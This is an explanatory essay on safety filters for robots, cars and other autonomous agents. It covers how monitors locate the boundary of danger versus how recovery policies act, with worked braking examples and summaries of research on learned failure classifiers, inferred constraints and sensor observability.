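# Why locating the boundary of danger is often harder than knowing how to recover

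## What the boundary of danger and a recovery are

A safety filter checks what an autonomous agent is about to do and replaces the action if it would lead to harm. The agent may be a car, a robot arm, or a program built on a language model that shops with someone's money. Control engineers developed the idea for machines whose position and speed they could measure, and reinvented parts of it under different names. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) gives these methods a single description with four parts. A *task policy* chooses actions to achieve the goal, where a policy is any rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. A *monitor* checks each action the task policy proposes. A *recovery policy*, which many authors call a fallback or backup policy, can take over from the task policy. An *intervention rule* determines which action the agent takes. In the simplest design,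 it lets an accepted action through and otherwise switches to the recovery policy; other designs search for the permitted action closest to the proposed one.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that an alarm alone prevents nothing and that some component must have the authority to intervene. The recovery matters even when it never runs, because a filter keeps the agent in situations where the recovery would still succeed. A car can therefore drive for years under a braking filter that never applies the brakes.

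The arrangement appeals to engineers because it lets them design the task policy and the safety filter separately. Hsu and colleagues show that with a perfect filter, one that overrides only the actions that would make failure unavoidable, a designer can ignore safety when building the task policy and still get the best performance that safety allows. For most robots of practical interest, nobody can compute such a filter. Real filters approximate it, and the errors can be in the monitor, the recovery, or both.

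### Failed, doomed and recoverable

A state is a description of the agent and its surroundings that is complete enough to predict what happens next. The *failure set* contains the states in which the harm has already happened, such as a car touching an obstacle or a bank balance below the month's living costs. The *unsafe set* contains the failure set and every state from which failure will follow whatever the agent does. *The region of inevitable collision* (LaValle, 2020) gives the plainest example, a vehicle doing 100 km/h two meters from a wall, which has not crashed yet but will. Roboticists call such a state an inevitable collision state, a name introduced in Fraichard and Asama's *Inevitable collision states*. The *boundary* is the edge of the unsafe set, and a useful monitor has to raise its alarm before the agent crosses it.

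A system can enter the unsafe set long before it enters the failure set. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) simulated a robot arm that had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. In one unsafe run of 28 steps, a failure classifier flagged only the final image, where the red blocks lay flat. The researchers' computed unsafe set already included step 14, when the blocks had just begun to tip, so an alarm triggered by visible failure would have come at least 14 steps too late.

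A third set, the *recoverable set*, is specific to one recovery policy and contains the states from which that policy avoids failure. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) test whether a state belongs to this set by running the recovery policy forward from it for a fixed number of steps. The state passes if the run never enters the failure set and ends in a state from which the policy can stay safe indefinitely. They call a proposed action a *hazard* if it takes the agent out of the recoverable set. The recoverable set never overlaps the unsafe set, but it may exclude some states outside the unsafe set, where this policy would fail but a better one would avoid failure.

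### A car that can only brake

Take a car traveling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) toward an obstacle that blocks the whole road. Its recovery is to brake as hard as it can. Half a second passes between the alarm and the moment the brakes bite. With speed *v*, delay *t* and deceleration *a*, the car needs a distance of

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*).

On any road, the car travels 20 × 0.5 = 10 m during the delay. If the tires can slow the car at 8 m/s², a round figure for dry asphalt, braking takes 400/16 = 25 m, and the last safe distance is 35 m. On a wet road where the tires can slow it at only 4 m/s², braking takes 400/8 = 50 m, and the last safe distance is 60 m. The recovery command is the same on both roads, but the boundary moves by 25 m, or 1.25 seconds of driving at 20 m/s.

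The braking term grows with the square of the speed, so the difference between the roads does too. The difference is about 6 m at 10 m/s and about 56 m at 30 m/s.

Working filters use this quantity. For example, the base filter in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) monitors the stopping margin, the room that would remain after stopping if braking began now, and mixes a braking command into the policy's command when the margin gets small.

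With the road fully blocked, hard braking is the best the car can do, so the unsafe set and braking's recoverable set share a boundary at 35 m. If the obstacle is instead a branch lying across one lane, the two boundaries differ. A car 30 m away can no longer stop in time, but it may be able to swerve.

If the monitor is set for dry asphalt but the road is wet, the alarm comes at 35 m. The delay uses up 10 m, and full braking over the remaining 25 m slows the car only to about 14 m/s before it hits the obstacle. Every position between 60 m and 35 m was a *miss*, an unsafe state or action that the monitor classifies as safe. If the monitor is instead set for a wet road and the road is dry, the car brakes at 60 m and stops with 25 m to spare. This is a *false alarm*, a safe state or action that the monitor classifies as unsafe. A designer can always get rid of misses by accepting more false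 alarms, but the limit of that strategy is a robot that never moves, which Hsu and colleagues remark some customers would return.

### Three versions of the claim

The wet road example suggests more generally that locating the boundary of danger is often harder than knowing how to recover. People can mean at least three things by this, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

One meaning is that the boundary is harder to *state*. "Brake hard" is a complete instruction, but stating the boundary takes a speed, a delay, a friction value and a formula, and beyond simple cases there is no formula. LaValle writes that no practical method can accurately determine whether a state lies in the region of inevitable collision, and Hsu and colleagues put the limit of the standard numerical method at about six continuous state variables. Nakamura and colleagues worked with an open bag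 of candy. Anyone can see that candy has spilled, but writing down when a bag held by its closed end is going to spill requires modeling the gripper, the soft bag, the candy and the table together. This example shows that boundaries can be hard to state, but it is weaker evidence that they are harder to state than recoveries, because nobody could easily write down the rescuing arm motion either, and the researchers had a computer learn both.

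Another meaning is that the boundary is harder to *learn from data*. One would expect this for the car, because a handful of examples is enough to teach full braking, whereas the boundary requires near-crashes on both sides of the line, on dry and wet roads. Nakamura and colleagues experimented with a simulated car that steers around a round obstacle using camera images and its heading. The problem is small enough to solve exactly, so they could grade both halves of the filter. The learned monitor missed about 1.4% of the truly unsafe states and raised false alarms on about 2.7% of the safe ones. The learned recovery kept the car safe from 240 of the 250 starting points where an exact solution could have done so. These scores measure different things, but they don't suggest that the boundary was harder to learn, at least from training data that covered the task well. When the researchers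 removed all right turns from the data, the monitor lost that means of recovery and classed as unsafe the states that only a right turn could save.

Finally, the claim can mean that when a filtered agent fails *in use*, the monitor is more often to blame. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) counted how many of their robots' failures happened with the recovery already running. The share was 95 to 98% in a simulated task of pulling one block out from among others, and zero in a physical task where a surgical robot avoided obstacles using an overhead camera. Failures with the recovery running count against the recovery, and the rest count against the monitor. But an alarm that comes too late also counts against the recovery, as Thananjeyan and colleagues note. The car on the wet road, for example, has its brakes fully on at the moment of impact, so the failure would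 count against the braking, although no driver could have braked better and the real error was a boundary 25 m out of place. The 95 to 98% is therefore an upper limit on the recovery's share of the blame.

Nakamura and colleagues found the same ambiguity in a hardware test. They trained their filter on bags of Skittles, then tested it on M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. With one of these bags, the filter began to override the dangerous motion before anything fell out, but the candy still spilled. They guess that the filter recognized the new bag as a candy bag but had learned the wrong physics for it. The test doesn't show whether an earlier override would have prevented the spill or whether only a different motion would have.

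### The case for the recovery

Someone who rejects the claim can use the same car example. The 35 m depends on what the car can do as well as on the road and the obstacle, so better tires or room to swerve would change it. In practice, a monitor also checks whether one chosen recovery would still work. Hsu and colleagues' definition allows a monitor to approve an action only if the given recovery can still keep the agent safe afterwards. On this view, asking how hard the boundary is to find makes no sense until someone has picked the recovery.

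*Human-AI Safety* (2024), which extends the theory to AI systems that interact with people, gives the claim some support. Its central theorem holds for any recovery, good or bad, provided the monitor accurately predicts whether that recovery will succeed. Accurate prediction therefore seems to be the important part, but a weak recovery still leads to unnecessary interruptions. If the car's best recovery is gentle braking at 2 m/s², it needs 10 + 100 = 110 m to stop. A flawless monitor for that recovery would interrupt the drive whenever anything stood within 110 m, even on a dry road where 35 m would be enough with better braking. A passenger might think the monitor was oversensitive, but the weak recovery causes these interruptions, and no improvement to the monitor would prevent them.

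In the exact theory, computing a single function, the safety value function, gives both the boundary of danger and the recovery. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* that the function's sign shows whether a state is unsafe, and that the action that raises it fastest is the best recovery.

In some settings, people can also recognize the danger but have no good response to it. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, criticize the guardrails around language-model agents for mostly classifying outputs as unsafe and blocking them, which leaves open what the agent should do next. If the agent is steering a car toward an obstacle at high speed, refusing to act causes the crash. Flying robots have a similar problem. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), which deals with robots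 whose perception has become unreliable, doing nothing counts as a safe recovery for a vehicle at rest at zero altitude, and a fallback executed naively can create new hazards. When no recovery exists, engineers sometimes have to redraw the boundary. For example, a robot with a limited field of view among moving objects cannot in general guarantee that it will never be in a collision. *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* instead guarantees that the robot will be standing still if a collision happens, and defines the states to avoid accordingly. According to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), most existing work on safety filters has gone into designing the recovery, which suggests that recovery is not the easy part.

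These arguments rule out saying which problem is harder in general, but they are weaker against the claim that locating the boundary is harder once a recovery is fixed. If a car is already braking as hard as it can on a wet road, the remaining error is about where the boundary lies, and improving the braking won't remove it. The claim seems most plausible where stopping is both possible and safe, and least plausible where the agent has to keep acting to avoid danger.

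### When the agent has only images or text

The braking calculations were given distance, speed and friction as numbers. A camera provides only pixels, and a shopping agent gets the text of a web page, so the monitor has to infer those quantities or do without them. At night a wet road and a dry one can produce nearly the same picture. At 45 m the car can still stop in time on the dry road but not on the wet one, and if the pictures are identical, a monitor that relies on them must give the same answer in both cases. If it accepts, it misses the danger on the wet road, and if it rejects, it raises a false alarm on the dry one. Mootz and colleagues prove more generally that when a safe state and an unsafe one look the same to a filter, it must be wrong about at least one of them, so a better classifier on the same input won't help.

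Sometimes the evidence of danger comes late. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes a simulated vehicle that can overheat in a hot region. An infrared camera shows its temperature throughout, but in the color camera the vehicle looks normal until it has left the region, when it appears burnt. Danger can also be invisible in text, because the harm lies in the consequences and the wording may not reflect them. For example, an agent's instruction to buy an item reads the same whether the account is full or nearly empty.

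These problems affect a simple recovery much less. Full braking needs no estimate of friction or distance, so a car that cannot distinguish wet asphalt from dry can still brake fully. To swerve, however, the car has to detect which lane is free.

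## Stating what counts as failure

Before a monitor can locate the boundary of danger, someone has to specify the harm. The usual form is a *margin function*, which gives each state a number that is negative inside the failure set and positive outside it. The simplest margin is a hand-written distance rule. For their simulated car, which had to avoid a round obstacle of radius 0.5 m, Nakamura and colleagues used

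ℓ = *x*² + *y*² − 0.5²,

where *x* and *y* are the car's position in meters from the obstacle's center. The margin is 0.75 at 1 m from the center, 0.11 at 0.6 m and −0.09 at 0.4 m, so its size shows how close the car is to failing as well as whether it has failed.

To write a rule that defines failure, engineers must know which measurements define the harm and be able to obtain them. In the block-lifting task, a red block counted as fallen when it leaned to within 1 radian (57°) of the table. The simulator supplied that angle, which a camera does not. Nobody has a comparable rule for spilled candy.

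### From labeled images to a margin

When no rule defines failure, people can sort images by hand. Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 runs of a robot arm handling an open candy bag and marked the images that showed an apparent spill. A *world model*, which learns to compress observations and predict the results of actions, turned each image into a *latent state* *z*, a long list of numbers. A second network, the failure classifier, then learned a score ℓ(*z*) to serve as the margin.

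Training adjusts the classifier to make a quantity called the hinge loss as small as possible:

loss = average over safe images of max(0, δ − ℓ(*z*)) + average over failed images of max(0, δ + ℓ(*z*)).

With δ = 0.75, a safe image that scores 0.9 adds nothing to the loss, and one that scores 0.2 adds 0.55. A failed image that scores 0.2 adds 0.95, and it adds nothing once its score falls to −0.75. Without δ, the classifier could score every image zero and have no loss.

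Labeling takes the most effort. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, could do it. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, tried eleven such models on images of a robot arm, each paired with a sentence naming the objects to avoid. The researchers still had to decide what "avoid" meant. They counted any contact, shift, tilt or spill as a violation, including when the robot pushed one object into another. They also trained a single filter that takes the sentence as an input. It reduced violations, but generalized only partly to constraints it wasn't trained on.

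### Why a yes-or-no label makes a poor margin

Once a safe image scores above δ, the hinge loss is zero, so training does not push the score any higher. A bag lying flat and a bag about to tip can therefore get the same score. The distance rule gives values that fall gradually toward the obstacle, but a margin learned this way tends to stay flat and then drop sharply at the edge of the failure set.

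The cliff carries over to the *safety value function*, which is the lowest margin the agent will reach from a state if it acts as safely as it can. A filter that only switches between the task policy and the recovery still works, because it only checks which side of a threshold the value is on. But a filter that looks for the smallest safe correction has to compare many actions, and on a plateau they all appear equally good.

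Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, studied a filter of the comparing kind. A *control barrier function* limits how fast an agent may approach the boundary. Their filter allows an action only if the value after it is at least a set fraction, such as 85%, of the best value available. They proved a bound on how steep the value function can be:

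*L*_V ≤ *L*_ℓ · max{1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γ*L*_f)}.

Here *L*_V and *L*_ℓ are the steepest slopes of the value function and the margin. *L*_f is the largest factor by which one time step can multiply the distance between two nearby states, and γ is a discount factor just below 1 that gives the near future more weight. With γ = 0.9 and *L*_f = 1.05, the value function can be at most about 1.8 times as steep as the margin.

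The researchers conclude that a smooth value function needs a smooth margin. But their upper bound proves only that a smooth margin is enough, so experiments have to show that a steep one does harm. The bound also requires γ*L*_f < 1. They trained with γ = 0.995, so *L*_f would have to stay below about 1.005, and they acknowledge that contact between objects can make it much larger.

Their remedy uses the same yes-or-no labels. During training, they pick a random point on the straight line between a safe latent state and a failed one, and penalize the classifier if its slope there differs from a small target. Another term pushes safe scores above failed ones, and the hinge loss, now with δ = 0, penalizes scores with the wrong sign. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) adds a similar slope penalty to its failure classifier.

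In a simulated driving task, the penalty cut the largest jump in the margin between consecutive time steps from 1.2 to 0.17, and the classifier recognized failures as well as before. The comparing filter's corrections were 45% smaller than a switching filter's with the penalty, but only 13% smaller without it.

The team then filtered a robot arm's learned policy for lifting the candy bag, with 20 trials from each of three starting positions. The unfiltered policy spilled candy in 62% of trials and completed the lift in the rest. Every filter prevented every spill, but the comparing filter completed the lift in 80% of trials with the smooth margin and 38% with the cliff-shaped one. In the remaining trials the arm stalled. The cliff-shaped margin therefore made the robot less useful but no less safe. Safety depended more on training the value function on the task policy's actions as well as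 the recovery's. In a separate test with a scripted unsafe lift, a version trained without this mix of actions spilled candy in 20% of trials.

A sudden drop in the margin can be more dangerous when the recovery uses the value function to choose its actions. In *Agile But Safe*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a four-legged robot, a Unitree Go1, to run at up to 3.1 m/s. Its recovery searches the value function for a speed and turn rate that count as safe. They use positive numbers for failure; with the sign flipped to match the other examples, their raw margin is −1 during an unwanted collision and +1 at all other times. To make the drop more gradual, they relabeled the last ten time steps of every simulated run that ended in a collision as 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and so on down to −1. Without this change, the learned value function missed collisions at the sides of obstacles and wrongly marked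 some areas in front of them as safe. The evidence is a set of maps around three obstacles, and He and colleagues don't report how many extra collisions the raw margin would cause.

Their softening also moves the edge of the failure set. Four of the ten relabeled steps come before the collision and still have negative margins, so the robot treats them as failures too. The slope penalty avoids this because it does not change the labels.

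### Late, early and wrong labels

People who label spills from images mark a spill once they can see it, which may be some time after the candy starts to slide. A monitor that relies on the classifier alone would therefore raise its alarm late. Late labels do little harm to a filter that computes the unsafe set, as long as sliding candy always becomes a visible spill, because that set includes every state from which a labeled failure must follow. This is why, in the block-lifting run, labels that began at step 28 still gave an unsafe set that reached back to step 14.

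Late labels do more damage when the agent can come to rest between the true failure and the labeled one. Suppose the car traveling at 20 m/s on a dry road must not cross a stop line, and the people labeling its camera images notice a crossing only when the car is 3 m past the line. The car needs 35 m to stop, so the computed boundary lies 35 m before the labeled failure, which is 32 m before the line. A car that brakes there stops 3 m over the line, and the monitor registers no failure. (If a failure never shows in the sensor data at all, more careful labeling can't help.)

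Labels can also come early. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), a person watches a handful of runs and stops the robot when they believe it has become unsafe, which is easy to do and needs no definition of failure. The warning system then imitates that person, up to a miss rate the user chooses, so if the person tends to stop the robot early, the robot will be cautious.

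Random labeling errors seem to do limited harm, at least in small tests. *TraCeS* (2025) describes a method that takes one label for a whole run and infers which moments were to blame. With 1,000 labeled runs, the agent stayed near or below the permitted level of violations until 20% of the labels were wrong, and then exceeded it slightly. The main effect of the errors was to make the agent more cautious, and it earned less reward. That caution comes from how this method handles uncertain predictions, so a plain hinge-loss classifier might not have the same effect.

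Rare false warnings can do more harm than frequent ones. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), a language-model agent writes its own safety rules after receiving bare warnings that an action was dangerous. In two of five simple grid worlds, false-warning rates of up to 50% did no damage. In a boat-racing world, a 5% rate ruined the agent's score, but the score recovered at 10% and above. The paper's explanation is that the agent overreacted to occasional false warnings, while frequent ones led it to distrust warnings that did not repeat. Chance could also explain the dip, since each test used only three rounds of three episodes.

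Having too few examples is a more ordinary problem. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), the failure classifier's accuracy ranged from 0.82 to 0.97 and generally improved with more recordings. A standard latent filter trained on the smaller datasets was unreliable.

### Naming a failure with a picture

A classifier trained on spills can guard only against spills, but what counts as a failure may change from day to day. A robot might have to keep crumbs out of one corner of a table today and sweep them into that corner tomorrow. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo et al., 2025) lets the user specify the failure at run time by showing a picture of it, such as chocolates lying in the forbidden corner.

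The world model turns the picture and the current camera image into latent states. A small network called a projector reduces each state to a vector of features relevant to failure. The filter compares the two vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and lower otherwise. The margin is the negative of this similarity, and a state counts as a failure if the similarity reaches a threshold. In training, the researchers treated any image in the world model's data as a possible failure, so the filter can use a new picture without retraining.

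The threshold determines the size of the failure set. Agrawal and colleagues set it by *conformal calibration*, which uses held-out examples to keep the error rate on similar new cases below a chosen level. They collect pairs of images that the user would regard as the same failure and rank the pairs by similarity. With 99 pairs and a tolerated miss rate of 10%, the threshold is the similarity of the 90th most similar pair, and a new matching pair has at least a 90% chance of reaching it. This guarantee covers only the similarity score. The researchers apply the same threshold to the value function and assume that its errors are small.

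In tests on a simulated car with 50 different failure pictures, the filter accepted about 8% of unsafe states as safe, and its recovery kept the car safe from 92% of 250 starting points. A filter trained to handle only one fixed failure scored 4% and 91%. Calibration controlled the size of the failure set. When the user's examples defined failure as coming within 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 m of the pictured position, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m, respectively.

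Two altered versions of the filter bear on whether the boundary or the recovery is harder to learn. When the researchers removed the projector, the monitor missed 48% of unsafe states, but the recovery still worked from 84% of the starting points. When they gave the filter only the projector's output, the monitor missed just 11%, but the recovery worked from only 50%. They attribute the poor recovery to the loss of information such as the car's heading, which the projector discards because similarity depends on position. So either half of a filter can fail while the other still works fairly well, depending on which information is missing.

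The team had a real robot arm replay 30 recorded sweeps that pushed chocolates across a table toward forbidden regions. With the filter running, the chocolates came closer than the threshold less than 2% of the time. When given a picture of a new forbidden region between two that fixed filters had learned, *AnySafe* identified the danger, but none of the fixed filters did.

The picture is easy to supply, but preparing the method to use it is harder. The projector learned to judge similarity from the measured positions of objects in 300 recordings, and the method handles only pictures like those in the world model's training data. Position is an obvious measure for sweeping, but for spills someone would have to decide how alike two spills are.

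### Inferring failure from safe behavior

*Inverse constraint learning* uses recordings of an expert completing tasks safely to infer what the expert was avoiding, so nobody has to describe failure. If a shortcut would earn more reward and the expert never takes it, something along it is probably forbidden.

Under ideal conditions, this recovers the unsafe set, also called the "backward reachable tube", rather than the failure set, such as the trees that a driver steers around in a forest. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) proved this result in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*.

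In their argument, an expert earns as much reward as possible without ever entering the failure set. The expert also avoids the unsafe set because, once inside it, they would fail whatever they did. Anyone who stays out of the unsafe set also stays out of the failure set, which lies inside it. The instructions "avoid the failure set" and "avoid the unsafe set" therefore have the same best policies, and no amount of safe driving can reveal which one the expert was following. The same reasoning applies to any set that lies between the two.

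It remains to show which of these sets the algorithm picks. The algorithm trains a learner on the expert's reward with no constraint at all. The proof assumes that both the learner and the expert get a bonus for varied behavior. The learner then visits every state at least occasionally, and the expert visits every state outside the unsafe set. Next, the algorithm trains a classifier to distinguish the learner's states from the expert's. The best possible classifier gives a state *s* the score

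*c*(*s*) = log(ρ_learner(*s*) / ρ_expert(*s*)),

where ρ is how often each of them visits *s*. Outside the unsafe set both frequencies are positive and the score is finite. Inside it the expert's frequency is zero and the score is infinite. The states with infinite scores are therefore exactly the unsafe set.

The weak point is the assumption that the expert visits every safe state. Real experts skip many safe states because they have no reason to go there, and the classifier marks those as forbidden too. Qadri and colleagues reduce the problem by pooling demonstrations from many tasks. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes a related error in a method that assumes the expert uses a particular controller. When the expert departs from that controller, the method can class safe but unvisited states as unsafe.

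To test the theory, Qadri and colleagues simulated a car driving around a circular obstacle. An agile version could change its speed and direction strongly, and a less agile version only weakly. For each version, they trained experts on about 200 combinations of start and goal, inferred a constraint from the demonstrations, and compared it with the unsafe set from a numerical solver. Both the unsafe set and the inferred constraint were larger for the less agile car. For the agile car, the unsafe set was nearly the same as the obstacle. The researchers suggest that earlier work hid the difference between the unsafe set and the obstacle because it commonly used agile systems. The inferred constraints matched the unsafe sets only approximately, with errors that the researchers attribute to thin coverage, and the test involved only one small system with three state variables.

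### Moving a constraint to another machine

An unsafe set depends on what a machine can do, so a constraint inferred from one machine may be wrong for another. Suppose the demonstrations come from cars that can brake at 8 m/s². At 20 m/s, their drivers always brake at least 35 m before an obstacle, so the inferred boundary is there. A truck with the same delay that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 60 m to stop, as the car did on the wet road. With the cars' boundary, the truck's alarm would come 25 m too late, and a constraint inferred from trucks would make a car brake 25 m too early.

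Engineers can correct the first of these errors but not the second. If they treat the cars' inferred set as a failure set and compute the states from which the truck cannot avoid entering it, they get the correct 60 m. Repeating the calculation with the trucks' set and the car's brakes leaves the boundary at 60 m, because a car at 59 m is already inside the set it must avoid.

Qadri and colleagues likewise conclude that a constraint from a less agile machine makes a more agile one too cautious. They also expect excess caution when a constraint moves from a moderately agile machine to a less agile one, but the truck is a counterexample. The cars' unsafe set lies inside the truck's, so a truck that stays out of its own unsafe set is not restricted further by the cars' constraint.

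They propose, but do not test, recovering the failure set itself by inferring constraints from several different machines and keeping only the states that all of them forbid. With cars and trucks, this would leave the cars' 35 m. Locating the obstacle would require a machine that could stop almost instantly.

More recent work tries to infer constraints from safe demonstrations with fewer other requirements. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, explain that methods from optimal control usually need the machine's equations of motion, while methods from reinforcement learning usually let the learner explore, which can lead to violations. Their method learns a model of the motion from the expert's recordings and uses it to generate nearby behavior that would have earned more reward. It treats that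 behavior as evidence of what is forbidden, so nobody has to drive unsafely. In simulation, it recovered constraints better than existing methods that also learn from fixed recordings. In its main form, it assumes a known reward and an expert who pursues it nearly optimally, so if a driver keeps 80 m back purely out of habit, the method may infer that 79 m is forbidden.

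## Checking that the observations can separate safe from unsafe

A monitor cannot distinguish safe states from unsafe ones if its input is the same in both, however carefully engineers define failure. Engineers can check for this before they train a monitor and use the result to decide whether to change the sensors or the network that compresses the sensor readings.

### Same input, same decision

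Let *x* be the true state, *y* = *g*(*x*) the sensor readings, and *z* = *E*(*y*) the latent state, where *E* is the encoder, the part of a world model that compresses observations. A monitor that works on latent states is a rule *r*(*z*, *u*) that accepts or rejects a proposed action *u*.

Suppose two states share the same latent state *z*, but the action *u* is safe in one and hazardous in the other. The rule receives the same *z* and *u* in both, so it gives the same answer and is wrong in one of them, as with the wet and dry roads. Mootz and colleagues point out that this argument covers safety value functions, control barrier functions and checks on the world model's own errors, because all are computed from *z* and *u*.

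If the sensors record the same thing in a safe state and an unsafe one, every encoder gives both the same latent state, and only a different sensor can separate them. If the recordings differ but the latent states don't, the encoder dropped the difference, and a different encoder may preserve it when given the same recordings.

Memory can sometimes replace a sensor. Two successive photographs can show how fast a ball is rolling, which a single one cannot, so many encoders take several frames. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026), a survey, adds that an agent can act to gather information. A car whose camera cannot distinguish wet asphalt from dry could brake hard briefly and estimate the grip from how quickly it slows.

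Memory helps only if the hidden quantity eventually affects what the encoder keeps. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, study a system in which the encoder keeps *x*₁ and drops *x*₂, and *x*₁ changes at the rate *u* + *cx*₂. A monitor that tracks *x*₁ over time can recover the hidden part as

*x*₂ = (rate of change of *x*₁ − *u*)/*c*.

With *c* = 0.01, this multiplies any error in the measured rate by 100. With *c* = 0, the hidden part leaves no trace.

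The physical example is a cart that balances a pole on a track extending 2 m to each side of the center. The encoder keeps only the pole's angle and angular speed. In one simulated run, the cart started at rest in the center. In another, it started 1.5 m to one side, moving outward at 0.5 m/s. The two runs produced identical latent histories, but the first cart left the track after 9.0 seconds and the second left at the opposite end after 1.8 seconds. No monitor using only those histories could have told the runs apart, and leaving out the cart's motion did not make the model's predictions of the pole any worse.

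### A camera that cannot see temperature

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, by Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, tests what happens when a sensor doesn't measure the quantity that determines safety. A robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax exceeded 72 °C. An infrared camera measures the temperature, but a color camera shows only whether some of the wax has melted. A filter using both cameras lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while one trained and run on color images alone failed to lift it in 17.

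The researchers propose a check that needs no robot trials. If *Y* is the safe-or-unsafe label and *X* the observation, the mutual information

*I*(*Y*; *X*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*)

is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the observation minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Dividing by *H*(*Y*) gives 0 for a useless observation and 1 for one that settles the question. They estimate a lower bound by training a simple linear classifier on the encoder's output. The color camera scored 0.22 and the infrared camera 0.80. Ordinary accuracy hid most of this gap, at 87% and 97%, because most of the images were safe. A low score does not show whether the sensor or the encoder is at fault, since the classifier reads the encoder's output. For wax, the physics points to the sensor.

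A high score can be misleading too. In another task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and spilling more than five grains counted as failure. Color images scored 0.96 because they show spilled rice clearly. But they don't show whether the bottle is full, so they are little help in predicting a spill. The color-only model put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that then caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger made this mistake once in 50 trials. A check on the sensors therefore has to test whether observations predict the outcome of an action, as well as whether they reveal a failure that has already happened.

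### What the missing information does to the recovery

The color-only wax filter had no thermometer, yet it usually failed during recovery rather than by raising its alarm too late. The wax's infrared brightness averaged 0.59 when the filter intervened, and overheating began at 0.75, so the typical alarm was early enough, although the timing varied widely. The recovery policy then left the pan on the hotplate.

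Kim and colleagues solved this without adding a sensor to the working robot. They trained the world model to reconstruct both color and infrared images from color input alone. The retrained filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. Its mutual information score stayed low, at 0.15, because the color images contained no more information than before. The alarms still came at scattered times, at an average brightness of 0.52, compared with 0.70 for the filter that received infrared images. The robot had learned that lifting a pan cools it, which is true at any temperature, but it still could not detect how close the wax was to overheating.

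The retrained filter is good evidence that a boundary can stay hidden after a system has learned the recovery. However, the test did not penalize early alarms. The task policy only held the pan still, so a filter that lifted it immediately would also have scored 20 out of 20.

The same team's simulation of the vehicle that looks burnt only after leaving a hot region shows a worse failure of the recovery. The color-only filter learned to stop inside the region, where the vehicle overheated without any visible sign of it. With infrared images, the filter accelerated out of the region. A hidden quantity can therefore corrupt a learned recovery as well as the monitor, because both learn from the same incomplete observations. Full braking programmed by an engineer avoids this problem because it isn't learned from those observations.

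For the rice, the researchers reduced the missed spills by setting a stricter threshold with conformal calibration. Both filters then let 14% of the spills through. When the bottle was empty and pouring was harmless, the filter with the touch sensor allowed 60% of the pours and the color-only filter allowed 18%. The color-only filter still could not detect which bottles were empty, so it refused most pours, harmless or not.

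### Noisy sensors and sensors that cost something to use

Real sensors more often blur the difference between safe and unsafe states than hide it completely. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) defines a measure of how much task-relevant information a sensor provides, and uses it to derive an upper bound on the expected reward of any policy. One of its examples is obstacle avoidance with a noisy depth sensor.

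In *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle*, Pacelli and Theodorou (2026) tighten this kind of limit. The earlier calculation measured how much information a sensor provides about an uncontrolled system, where the state wanders widely and each reading appears very informative. A good controller keeps the state in a small region, so the readings add less. On a simple problem with a known best solution, the new limit reached over 80% of the true minimum cost at moderate sensor noise. Such limits can show that a sensor is inadequate for a task, but because they apply to the whole agent, they don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the monitor and how much from recovery.

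If a robot has a useful sensor but cannot read it continuously, the monitor can choose when to read it. *Information-Driven Active Perception for k-step Predictive Safety Monitoring* (Udupa and Fu, 2026) trains a policy that selects which sensor to query. The policy minimizes the remaining uncertainty about whether a failure will occur within the next *k* steps, plus a penalty for switching sensors. It therefore favors sensors that help predict failure, which the color camera in the rice task could not do.

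### Why encoders drop what the camera recorded

Many world models learn by predicting their own next latent state. This training favors features that help predict that state, and some features that matter for safety don't help.

*Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) isolates the effect with 12 × 12 pixel images. A patch in one corner shows which action will earn a reward, and it changes at random from step to step. When the model was trained only on prediction, a linear classifier could read the patch from its latent state with 51% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Enlarging the latent state from 16 numbers to 1,024 raised accuracy only to 56%. Adding a loss for predicting the reward raised it to 100%, or to 77% when only 2% of the examples had rewards. An encoder trained to reconstruct the whole image also kept the patch, along with everything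 irrelevant. The environments are tiny and artificial, so the results show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, prove that prediction can be perfect while the encoder drops exactly what a controller needs. Their proof concerns linear systems. Split the state into a part *x*ᵤ that grows unless someone corrects it, like the lean of a balanced pole, and a part *x*ₛ that dies away by itself. Suppose the part that dies away follows

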